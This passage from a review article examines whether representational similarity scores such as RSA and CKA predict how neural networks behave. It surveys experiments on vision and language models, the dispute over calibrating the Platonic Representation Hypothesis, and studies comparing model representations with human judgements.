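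The premise about the last layer also needs support. Networks that solve the same task have similar outputs, but the theorem requires an affine match between their final layers, and Nielsen and colleagues' construction shows that nearly identical probabilities don't ensure one. It isn't known whether such a construction could satisfy the minimality condition on a hard task. Real networks would in any case match only approximately, and the approximate version of the theorem has a bound that weakens with every layer:

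$$\text{fraction of units matched}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{e^2\prod_{\ell}L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d}$$

Here $e$ is the mismatch at the last layer, $\theta$ is the accuracy required of each match, and $L_\ell$ limits how much error can grow as it passes back through layer $\ell$. If $e^2/d = 0.001$, $\theta = 0.9$, and the error can double at each of five layers, the right-hand side is about −101, so the bound guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the constants for any real architecture, so it is unclear whether the bound guarantees anything in practice.

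Even if every condition holds, the conclusion covers which units exist, not how strongly each one responds. For example, two ReLU networks whose layers hold $(a,\ 0.3b)$ and $(0.3a,\ b)$ are strongly aligned, yet their CKA is only 0.18. Duplicate units have a similar effect. Yamins and Nayebi accept this, and cite an earlier version of Theiss and colleagues' work in showing that raw RSA and CKA scores can differ arbitrarily between networks with the same function. They propose removing the redundant part before comparing. They also predict that among networks that do well on a hard task, regression-based scores will track behaviour better than RSA or CKA.

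The theory also has a limit for inferring behaviour. It assumes that two networks solve the same task and derives that their internal units are similar. It does not establish how they will behave on a different task, where each may use the shared units differently.

### Signal, noise and the amount of data

Alignment also depends on properties of a task other than its difficulty. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) study pairs of identical linear "student" networks, each with one hidden layer, that learn the same task from separate samples. A "teacher" generates each training answer by applying a fixed linear rule to random inputs and adding noise. To measure alignment, Umar and Laio calculate how much knowing that two items are close neighbours in one student narrows down their distance in the other.

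In this setting alignment depends on a single correlation $\rho$, for which they derive a formula. Let $q$ be the signal-to-noise ratio and $\alpha$ the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions:

$$\rho=\frac{q}{q+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}\ \ (\alpha>1),\qquad \rho=\frac{\alpha\,q}{q+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\ \ (\alpha<1)$$

The formula gives these values:

| Examples per input dimension ($\alpha$) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
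|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ when signal-to-noise ratio is 1 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| $\rho$ when signal-to-noise ratio is 5 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Cleaner data always increases alignment, but adding more data can reduce it. Alignment vanishes when the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions. At this interpolation threshold, a student can just fit every training answer, including the noise, and fitting the noise severely distorts its weights. Each student has different noise, so the distortions remove any alignment between the two. Umar and Laio found the same dip, though not to zero, in ReLU networks and in image classifiers trained with some wrong labels.

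Greater alignment between two networks doesn't imply better generalization, and closely aligned networks can both generalize badly. With plenty of data, students that learned from sources with different signal-to-noise ratios make equally large errors on new inputs, but those with the higher ratio align more closely with each other. With very little data, a higher ratio increases both their alignment and their errors, apparently because a stronger signal leaves more for the students to miss.

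That result distinguishes alignment from correctness, but not from similar behaviour, which coincides with alignment in the linear case. Umar and Laio assume that training starts from small weights, which leaves each student's hidden layer varying along a single direction. The output is the activity along that direction multiplied by a constant, so $\rho$ is also the correlation between the two students' outputs. This geometric score therefore predicts whether the two networks will agree on new inputs of the same kind, because the hidden layer contains nothing that the output doesn't use. If even one neuron in one of the students responded to inputs without affecting the output, $\rho$ would no longer match the correlation between outputs.

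## Experiments on networks built to differ

The proofs establish which networks can exist, but not how often training produces networks that score as similar and behave differently. Researchers can also decide in advance what a network will compute, train it, and then calculate the usual similarity scores. Because they know where two networks differ, they can check whether the scores fall accordingly. These experiments show how much two networks' behaviour can differ while a score stays high, but they reveal little about how common such differences are in practice, because the researchers introduced them deliberately.

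### Different features with the same geometry

If the kitchen example included only cherries and ladles, kind and size would vary together. When two features vary together across a sample, systems that register different features can have the same geometry. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, and built several pairs of systems that show it.

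The simplest pair of systems is two formulas for the similarity of points in a plane. One uses the straight-line distance between two points, and the other uses only the angle between them as seen from the origin. With one cluster of points around (1, 8) and another around (8, 1), both formulas separate the clusters well, and the two sets of similarities are highly correlated. If the clusters are around (1, 1) and (8, 8) instead, their centres are just as far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin. The angle-based formula then largely fails to separate them, and the correlation is low. The formulas are unchanged, so the drop in correlation comes entirely from the choice of points.

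Dujmović and colleagues then tested real image classifiers. They trained one network (VGG-16, a standard design) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as dogs, ships and airplanes. For other networks, they altered one pixel in every photograph, at a position that depended on the category, so that a network could classify the photographs by that pixel alone. In one version, they chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated at more than 0.90 with the distances between categories in the first network. For example, if that network placed dogs near cats, the dog pixel was near the cat pixel. In two other versions, the correlation was about zero or negative.

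All the networks trained with the pixel classified new pictures perfectly when it was present, but performed near chance (10% for ten categories) without it. The ordinary network did equally well with or without the pixel. On normal photographs, the two kinds of network therefore behave about as differently as they could.

On pictures containing the pixel, the RSA score between the ordinary network and the network with matched pixel positions was close to the ceiling, about the same as between two ordinary networks. It was much lower for the other two arrangements. On pictures without the pixel, it was low for all three.

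The two networks gave the same answers on the pictures that produced the near-ceiling score. The score misleads only if someone uses it to predict the networks' answers on photographs without the pixel, and RSA calculated on those photographs would have shown the difference. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against inferring generalization from a score on one set of items, but weaker evidence against inferring behaviour on those same items. In the other two arrangements, the networks also classified every marked picture correctly but their RSA scores were far lower, so networks can behave alike on a set of items without having similar geometry.

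The score depended on where the pixels were. Dujmović and colleagues argue that this would not happen if the matched networks had learned similar representations and differed only in their final classifiers. That seems right, though another choice in the experiment probably also raised the score. They calculated RSA on the five pictures per category that produced responses closest to the network's average response for that category. This makes distances between categories dominate the comparison, and the pixel positions imitated those distances.

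Dujmović and colleagues also used the same method to compare networks with macaque brains. They took 3,200 pictures that monkeys had viewed in an earlier study and added a small white patch to each, in a position that depended on the picture's category. The patch positions followed the representational geometry of the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched that cortex as well as an ordinarily trained network did, although the monkeys had never seen a patch.

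Dujmović and colleagues made a last comparison using the 92 pictures from the study by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. This time they positioned the pixels by hand, using the category hierarchy instead of brain data, so that pixels for animate things were near one another and pixels for faces were near those for other faces. Networks that relied on these pixels matched human inferior temporal cortex as closely as an ordinary network did, while random positions gave a significantly lower score. This is the most worrying result because colour, texture and many other features of natural images are also likely to follow the hierarchy to some extent, and any of them might produce a similar score.

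Dujmović and colleagues conclude that high RSA scores are likely to lead to mistaken inferences. They concede that inserting a confound by hand does not show that confounds explain existing results, and it is hard to list all the features that vary together in a set of photographs. Using stimuli in which the suspected features vary independently would be a more direct check.

### Features that barely affect the score

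In the eight-item example, the feature that one system acted on was faint by assumption. Ordinary training can produce the same situation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two unrelated features of a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value at one position, and the hard feature was whether the number of ones in four other positions was odd. Each feature had its own output, and after training both outputs were perfectly accurate on new strings.

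The two features therefore matter equally to what the network does. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for around 5%. If one keeps only the two directions in which that layer varies most, the network still gets the easy feature right every time but does no better than chance on the hard one.

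A signal can be faint in a layer's geometry and still fully determine an output. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether one network used its faint signal for the hard feature by intervening on the layer. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the patterns that go with its two values, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference for every item. Moving the patterns along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature and did not affect its answers about the easy one, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature also took a smaller change than reversing those about the easy feature.

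Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance due to that feature keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduces the imbalance but does not eliminate it.

The rest of the gap seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. For example, a network can detect that exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "either, but not both", or by checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate patterns. By contrast, the natural ways of representing a single input are all equivalent up to a linear map. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs as part of it.

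Because there are many ways to compute a hard function, two networks can compute the same one through patterns that don't line up. The 2024 experiments trained five networks for each pair of features. Under RSA, two networks that both computed odd-or-even functions could be less similar to each other than each was to a network that computed only simple features. Using cosine distance instead of straight-line distance gave similar results.

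The 2025 paper gives two more cases. A network trained on both an easy and a hard task looks very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task, even though it shares a task with each. Networks trained on several hard tasks look less like one another than like networks trained on several easy tasks that use the same inputs.

The last case shows a problem with noise ceilings, which researchers often use to interpret a model's score. A noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given how closely individual people or animals agree with one another. If two individuals compute something important in incompatible ways, their disagreement lowers the ceiling as though it were noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the easy-task networks would exceed such a ceiling for the hard-task networks despite being unable to do any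 of the hard tasks.

Difficulty is only one source of bias. Features that appear in 10% of the training data take up less variance than equally difficult features that appear in 50%, and in transformers, features that come earlier in the output tend to take up more. The direction of the bias also varies. Networks trained to classify the colour, texture and shape of objects learn colour most easily, and plain convolutional networks represent it most strongly. But ResNets, which add connections that skip over layers, represented shape most strongly in the same task, and the bias changed again when the pictures held several objects. Giving harder features more weight would therefore not be enough to correct for the bias.

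One of the 2024 results gives some support to inferring behaviour from geometry. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of the finished networks to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well, then tested them on cases where the two features disagreed. The classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature when both features had been highly predictive, and about equally on the two when both had been weak predictors. So a feature's strength in the geometry is a poor guide to what the network's current outputs depend on, but a better guide to what a new readout will learn from the same layer. Two networks dominated by the same easy feature may well generalize alike in that respect, even if all their weaker features differ.

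### The same geometry with different neurons

The networks in these experiments differed in which features of the input they used. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed how the work was distributed among neurons. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, an extra training term pushed neurons that preferred the same digit to respond alike, so that the 800 units before the output formed specialised groups. There were 20 networks of each kind, each with a different random start.

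The first four rows of the table compare each kind of network with ordinary networks. The measure of neuron grouping, called Gromov–Wasserstein similarity, represents each neuron as a point, with neurons that respond alike close together, and compares the shapes of the resulting clouds. The fifth row shows how much the network relies on the same units for different digits.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist groups |
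|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes score (1 is a perfect fit) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron grouping | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap between digits in the units used | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The differences are statistically significant in the last three rows but not in the first three. The networks with specialist groups also had more class-specific pathways, meaning that units that preferred the same digit were more likely to have similar weights. A researcher tracing which neurons produce an answer would therefore find different things in the two kinds of network, and RSA and CKA would not have detected this difference.

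This is partly by design. The scores ignore rotation, which redistributes activity among neurons, so they must also ignore many differences in what individual neurons do. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that nobody designed these measures to show that two networks have the same circuits. The measures are still somewhat sensitive. With the extra training term five times as strong, RSA with an ordinary network fell to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936, while accuracy on normal digits was still 98.3%.

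Whether the two kinds of network behave differently is less clear. The evidence is mainly the accuracy on blurred digits, which averages the three strongest levels of blur. Here are the results level by level, where chance is about 0.10:

| Level of blur | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 0.986 | 0.870 | 0.621 | 0.432 | 0.305 | 0.216 |
| Networks with specialist groups | 0.983 | 0.873 | 0.610 | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.204 |
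| p-value | 0.004 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.70 |

No single level of blur gives a significant difference. Averaging levels 4 to 6 gives a gap of 3.6 percentage points, and including levels 2 and 3 would reduce it to 2.3. Bertram and colleagues report standard errors of 0.010 and 0.013, which give the 3.6-point gap a rough 95% interval of 0.4 to 6.8 points. With 20 networks in each group, these standard errors also imply that accuracy has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points among the ordinary networks and 5.8 among the others. The gap between the two groups is smaller than the usual variation among networks trained in the same way.

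A gap of this size suggests that the extra training term makes networks slightly worse on blurred digits on average. The grouping of neurons may not be the cause, because the term also sharpened individual neurons' responses and changed the connections between them, as Bertram and colleagues note. Average accuracy is also a crude measure of behavioural alignment, since two networks that each get 30% of blurred digits right may be right about different digits. Finding out would require comparing their individual errors.

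In these tables, networks with nearly the same geometry also behaved nearly the same. The experiment shows that RSA and CKA can miss a large difference in internal organisation, but it provides little evidence that they miss large differences in behaviour. People sometimes need to predict only behaviour.

Bertram and colleagues also examined how much of a population is needed for a high score. In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of neurons was enough for near-maximum scores against the full population. They then compared samples of about 100 neurons covering the whole range of response types with samples of the same size drawn from ten tight clusters. For one visual area viewing moving gratings, both kinds of sample had an RSA score of 0.88 with the full population, but a simple classifier that labels each stimulus by its nearest neighbours had an accuracy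 of 0.80 with the broad samples and 0.20 with the clustered ones. Each accuracy is an average over five samples, and the reported spread implies that every sample scored either 0 or 1, so the drop reflects a difference of three samples out of five. In most of the other datasets, the classifier did about equally well with both kinds of sample.

### Human-like geometry with eight possible answers

A network can have a representational geometry close to people's even if it can sort images into only a few classes. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained image classifiers on about a million photographs from ImageNet, replacing the dataset's 1,000 categories with as few as two broad classes.

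To make the classes, they took a pretrained model such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, and found the directions along which its representations vary most. They split the photographs at the median along three of these directions, which gave eight classes of between about 94,000 and 221,000 photographs each. They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels.

Mehta and Bonner compared the networks' hidden layers with brain recordings and with human similarity judgements from 4.7 million odd-one-out trials covering 1,854 kinds of object. Measured by RSA, networks trained on eight classes matched higher visual areas in people and macaques at least as well as the same design trained on 1,000 categories. On the similarity judgements, they scored higher than the 1,000-category network and every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP, which had supplied the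 labels. Coarse training on only 10,000 photographs still beat 1,000-category training on the full collection.

The choice of classes matters. Networks trained on labels based on raw pixel values matched the brain less well than an untrained network. The labels based on CLIP are coarse, but they also carry some of what CLIP learned from a much larger dataset. However, networks trained on eight classes that Mehta and Bonner specified themselves, by combining natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also did better on the human judgements than networks trained on 1,000 categories.

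An eight-class network can only output one of eight groups, which gives at most three bits of information about a picture. With the hand-specified classes, at least 125 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories must share a single correct answer. The 1,000-category network of the same design identifies the right category 74% of the time. The eight-class network is nevertheless more similar to people, so choosing between the two on that basis would favor a network that cannot identify a specific category such as gorilla.

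Mehta and Bonner call the match with human judgements behavioural alignment, but they compared human behaviour with the networks' hidden layers and left out the final outputs. The result could still be relevant to some network behaviour. With a readout that picked the odd one out by comparing distances in the hidden layer, the eight-class network would probably agree with people more often than the 1,000-category network, since that choice depends only on those distances. The hidden layer may also contain finer distinctions that a new readout could recover. Mehta and Bonner say that human recognition of fine categories clearly requires learning more than a few broad distinctions.

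The explanation is probably similar to the one for easy features. People judge animals, food and vehicles to be very different from one another, and a network trained on broad divisions exaggerates those differences. Most pairs among the 1,854 objects come from different broad groups, so these differences largely determine the score. Mehta and Bonner also checked individual objects and found that the eight-class network was closer to people for 82% of them. But this check compares each object with all the others, so the gorilla's score depends mainly on its distance from things like engines and asparagus, and doesn't isolate whether the network arranges apes as people do.

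Yamins and Nayebi argue that hard tasks force networks to converge. Their theorem concerns networks that solve the same hard task, so this finding doesn't contradict it. But a high RSA score with people is weak evidence that a network has solved a hard task, because in these experiments the score rose when the task became much coarser.

### Matching part of a language model's memory

In all these cases, researchers changed the training and measured the resulting geometry. In a language model, researchers can impose the match directly. When the model generates text, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token (a word or part of a word), and the model uses this store to process later tokens. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) overwrote parts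 of the store in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers.

Researchers instructed a model to answer a question about a dead sourdough starter as a terse, deadpan emergency nurse. In a separate run, the model answered the same question in the role of Priya, an anxious and apologetic coding bootcamp graduate. They then replaced the keys and values stored in the nurse run with those from the Priya run, in some or all layers, as the model generated up to 50 tokens. To measure style, they counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um", "oh no" and "I'm so sorry".

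In the table, local alignment is the stored values' similarity to Priya's minus their similarity to the nurse's, measured in the replaced layers. The shift at layer 28 is positive if the model's internal state there is closer to Priya's typical state than to the nurse's.

| Layers replaced | Local alignment | Shift at layer 28 | Priya phrases per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.91 | −1.38 | 0.3 |
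| 9–20 | 0.89 | +3.83 | 15.5 |
| 21–31 | 0.84 | +4.09 | 10.5 |
| All | 0.87 to 0.94 | +3.96 | 24.8 |

Local alignment is high because the replaced layers contain Priya's numbers exactly, but the effect on the text depended on which layers were replaced. Replacing the early layers left the text fluent, on topic and almost free of Priya's phrases. Replacing the middle layers, the late layers or all the layers introduced her phrases, but only replacing the middle layers did so without heavy repetition. The proportion of distinct words in the text was 0.77 for the middle layers, 0.65 for full replacement and 0.39 for the late layers. Full replacement produced strings like "three months, three months, three months".

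Alignment in the early layers did not predict style, but the state at layer 28, much closer to the output, distinguished the replacement that failed from the three that had an effect. The layer 28 state did not predict repetition, which varied widely among three conditions with almost the same shift.

The transplanted store also contained a record of words Priya had already produced, which might explain the effect without any change of persona. To test this, Sun and colleagues ran both personas over an identical sequence of tokens, so that only the instructions differed. The shifts at layer 28 kept their signs. Priya's phrases still appeared after replacing only the middle layers (10.7 per 100 words) or only the late layers (9.2). With full replacement, however, they fell from 24.8 to 3.3, which suggests that much of the original effect depended on the imported words. The proportion of different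 words also dropped to 0.60 for the middle layers, reducing their advantage.

The behavioural measure is unreliable because hesitations and apologies, though typical of Priya, may also appear when a model's text is breaking down. Sun and colleagues therefore do not claim to have controlled the persona. They tested one model, one question and one pair of personas, with ten samples for each condition. They chose that pair because the two personas were unusually far apart inside the model.

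These doubts about the phrase count matter least for the early-layer result, since there were almost no phrases to count. That result is consistent with the principle that identical representations and identical mappings give identical outputs. The stored values matched exactly and the model's weights never changed, but the next token also depended on the nurse's instructions through the 24 layers that Sun and colleagues had not altered. The principle applies only if the match covers everything the rest of the computation uses, and an alignment score for a single layer or a band of layers does not establish that.

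## Comparisons among models and between models and people

Researchers have also compared ordinary models, which were not trained or altered to break the link between similarity scores and behaviour. These comparisons give a better idea of how much geometry such models share and how well that geometry predicts their behaviour.

### The Platonic hypothesis and the dispute over calibration

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in architecture, training data and type of input. For example, a photograph of a surfer and its caption represent the same scene. A good vision model should therefore place the photograph relative to other photographs in much the same way as a good language model places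 the caption relative to their captions.

Much of the evidence came from a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. Researchers give a vision model about a thousand photographs and a language model their captions. For each item, they list the ten closest items in each model, then count how many are on both lists. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap grew as the language models became more capable.

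Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned photographs. They identified two reasons why larger models can look more alike without being so. The first is that larger models have wider layers, and when a layer has many units relative to the number of items, its CKA score is well above zero even against unrelated data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) had already reported that independent random data can drive uncorrected CKA to its maximum, and that scrambling the pairing between stimuli and brain responses barely changes the score. The second reason is that larger models have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best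 match, and the best score expected by chance rises with the number of comparisons.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the items. They randomly reassign captions to photographs, recompute the best match over all pairs of layers, and repeat this many times. The threshold $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

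A perfect match still scores 1, and anything below the threshold scores 0.

Before calibration, linear CKA with the vision models correlated at 0.86 with language-model capability. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45, and reduced the one for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only nearby items showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seem to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, because little evidence for shared global distances does not prove that models don't share them.

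*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this contrast changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours records only which items are close, while CKA uses numerical relations among all the items. The paper therefore adds a measure that covers the whole layout but does not compare distances. For each model, it builds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item, and then counts the links that two models' trees share. This overlap also grew with capability after calibration. When the shared links were also required to have similar lengths, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

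The length requirement was strict, however, so two models can fail the test without disagreeing much about distances. A shared link counts for $\exp(-|\log r|/\tau')$, where $r$ is the ratio of its two lengths after rescaling and $\tau'$ is a tolerance. At the middle setting, $\tau'=0.01$, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other counts for less than a thousandth of its full value.

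Shi, Han and colleagues challenged both results in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). They point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly measures local neighbours a second time.

Their criticism of the calibration starts from the scores to expect by chance. For randomly paired items, the averages are

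$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mutual nearest neighbours}]=\frac{k}{m-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{m-1}$$

Here $m$ is the number of items, $k$ is the number of neighbours on each list, and PR is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions in which a layer's responses vary. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, the first average is 0.01 for every pair of models. The second average is 0.10 if both participation ratios are 100, and 0.29 if both are 300.

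A pair of small models might have a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, while a pair of larger models has a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.29. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.30, so the larger models look less aligned after calibration. The problem is worse when researchers report the best match over all layers, because that match may come from layers with a low chance score, while the threshold depends mainly on layers with a high one. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues predicted the drop from features of the individual models alone. When they calibrated CKA at the middle or last layer, with the preprocessing that Huh and colleagues had used, the trend kept its original direction.

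The calibration is still necessary because uncorrected scores rise with width and depth. But if a trend disappears under one procedure, that is weak evidence against global convergence, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the question remains open.

CKA can also be low when two systems agree extensively. The kitchen systems A and B rank all six distances in the same order, but their CKA is only 0.94, and it can be much lower with more items. Shi and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified model of contrastive learning, which trains networks to place matching items close together. As the samples grow, two learners with different training objectives come to rank all distances in the same order, while their CKA stays below 1.

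Agreement about neighbours also seems coarse. A 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, using up to a million image and caption pairs, found that the overlap collapses as the dataset grows if the number of neighbours stays fixed. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours among a million photographs resemble the original far more closely than the ten nearest among a thousand. The overlap survives if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the dataset, to 10,000 in the larger set. Models may therefore agree that a photograph belongs with other beach scenes without agreeing on which beach scene it most resembles.

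Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, give a more direct impression of how much models' representations have in common. They rotated the representations of 21 image classifiers into a common space, without stretching them, and tested 5,000 new pictures. For every classifier, a picture's representation was closest to another model's representation of the same picture at least 64% of the time, where chance is 0.02%. Rotation preserves the distances within each model, so the models' arrangements of the pictures must have a lot in common. But a match only requires a picture to be nearer to its counterpart than to the other 4,999, so the distances could still differ considerably between models. Along each dimension of the common space, the average correlation between models was between 0.35 and 0.53.

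All these results depend on which pictures researchers use. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) warn in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* that researchers usually measure similarity on one dataset at a time, and that the result may not hold on another. The apparent convergence might partly reflect the datasets that machine-learning researchers commonly use.

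### From shared geometry to shared content and use

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that even perfect convergence would not establish what the shared representations are about. The argument relies on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, in which case the horse causes an error, or it might represent both dogs and dimly lit horses, in which case there is no error. The correlations are the same either way. Measures such as CKA compare patterns of response, so they cannot determine what the state represents in either system.

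One view in philosophy is that a state's content depends on its function, including what later parts of the system do with it. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying the role that activations play in particular tasks. Their objection applies to the claim that models are converging on the structure of reality itself, but not to the more modest claim that models learn similar statistical structure. It may also matter less for predicting behaviour, since that requires knowing what each system does with a state. Two systems that both treat a dim horse as a dog will make the same mistake, whatever the state represents.

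In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for such a difference in use among 14 language models, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same one (0.906).

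These scores are not corrected for chance, so the high ones are hard to interpret. Untrained networks with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. CKA was 0.912 on five problems that every model solved, but even unrelated models would score highly with so few problems and layers more than a thousand units wide. The same effect could explain the higher score for differing answers if those comparisons used fewer problems. Chance inflation cannot produce a low score, so the 0.274 is better evidence that the later layers diverge. Part of the drop could still come from a lower chance score in those layers if their activity spreads over fewer directions.

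Usama and Chang also found that a classifier trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly could do the same for another model with 66% accuracy. Removing the relevant directions from a model's activations changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers. They conclude that models share this information without using it. The evidence for sharing is thin, since always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time. A signal about whether the model will be right also has no obvious use in choosing an answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models use shared information about the problem itself.

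### Evidence that geometry tracks behaviour

The most favourable evidence comes from Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of pictures, including silhouettes, stylised images, faces and flowers. For each model and dataset, they trained a linear readout on a late layer, usually the second to last. Their behavioural measures compared the readouts on new pictures by the probabilities they assigned to each category, which categories they confused, and which pictures they got right.

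Pairs of models with similar geometry tended to behave similarly. These are the average correlations between each measure of representational similarity and the behavioural measures:

| Measure | Correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity fits a regression from one model's activations to another's. The regression can map a complex representation onto a simpler one and still predict well. Bo and colleagues note that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones. Measures that preserve the overall layout of a representation do not allow such a mapping.

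The models included untrained versions of four designs, so at least 60 of the 171 pairs must have combined a trained network with an untrained one. Any measure that separates these two groups will correlate with behaviour, and Procrustes separated them far better than linear predictivity did. The table does not show how well Procrustes or CKA predicts differences in behaviour among trained models, which people usually want to compare. For the same reason, the table is not a fair test of Yamins and Nayebi's prediction that regression-based scores will track behaviour better among networks that do well on a hard task.

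The behaviour also came from readouts that Bo and colleagues trained themselves. Harvey and colleagues proved that CKA measures the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two systems, so one would expect CKA to do fairly well here. This limitation may be minor for image classifiers, because their own last step is usually a linear readout of the same layer. It is more serious for language models, whose answers depend on much more computation after the layer being compared.

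### Language models' representations and their answers

Researchers can directly compare a language model's representations with the answers it gives when asked. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, tested 32 models on 2,539 questions about which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. At least 17 people had answered each question. They counted a model's representations as choosing the word whose activations were more similar to the third word's. They also prompted the instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, to answer in text.

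The table gives the proportion of choices that matched the human majority. Guessing would give about 0.50, and the proportion for individual people was 0.82. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Instruction-tuned model | Best layer | Prompted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
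| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The representations of small models matched people's choices about as well as those of larger models, but the small models' answers matched them less well than the larger models' answers did. Trouble with the answer format explains little of this difference, since only 4% of the smallest Qwen model's answers were invalid. It does explain the results for the OpenELM models, which gave no valid answers even though their representations scored between 0.77 and 0.81 after instruction tuning.

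These results are clear evidence that a representation can contain information the system does not use. A small model's layers contain a human-like arrangement of words, but the rest of the model does not use it to produce an answer. Judged by their representations alone, the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models would have seemed equally human-like.

Linhardt and colleagues suggest that representational alignment may form an approximate upper bound on behavioural alignment. The results fit this, with small exceptions such as Gemma-2-9B, but the bound may have another cause. The best scores for representations and for answers are all close to 0.82, the level at which individual people match the majority. If the ambiguity of the questions limits both scores, the answers could approach the same level without depending on the representations. Each model's representational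 score also comes from its best layer, chosen with the same questions, which raises the score slightly. In principle, a model could also combine several layers to give better answers than any one layer's similarities would suggest.

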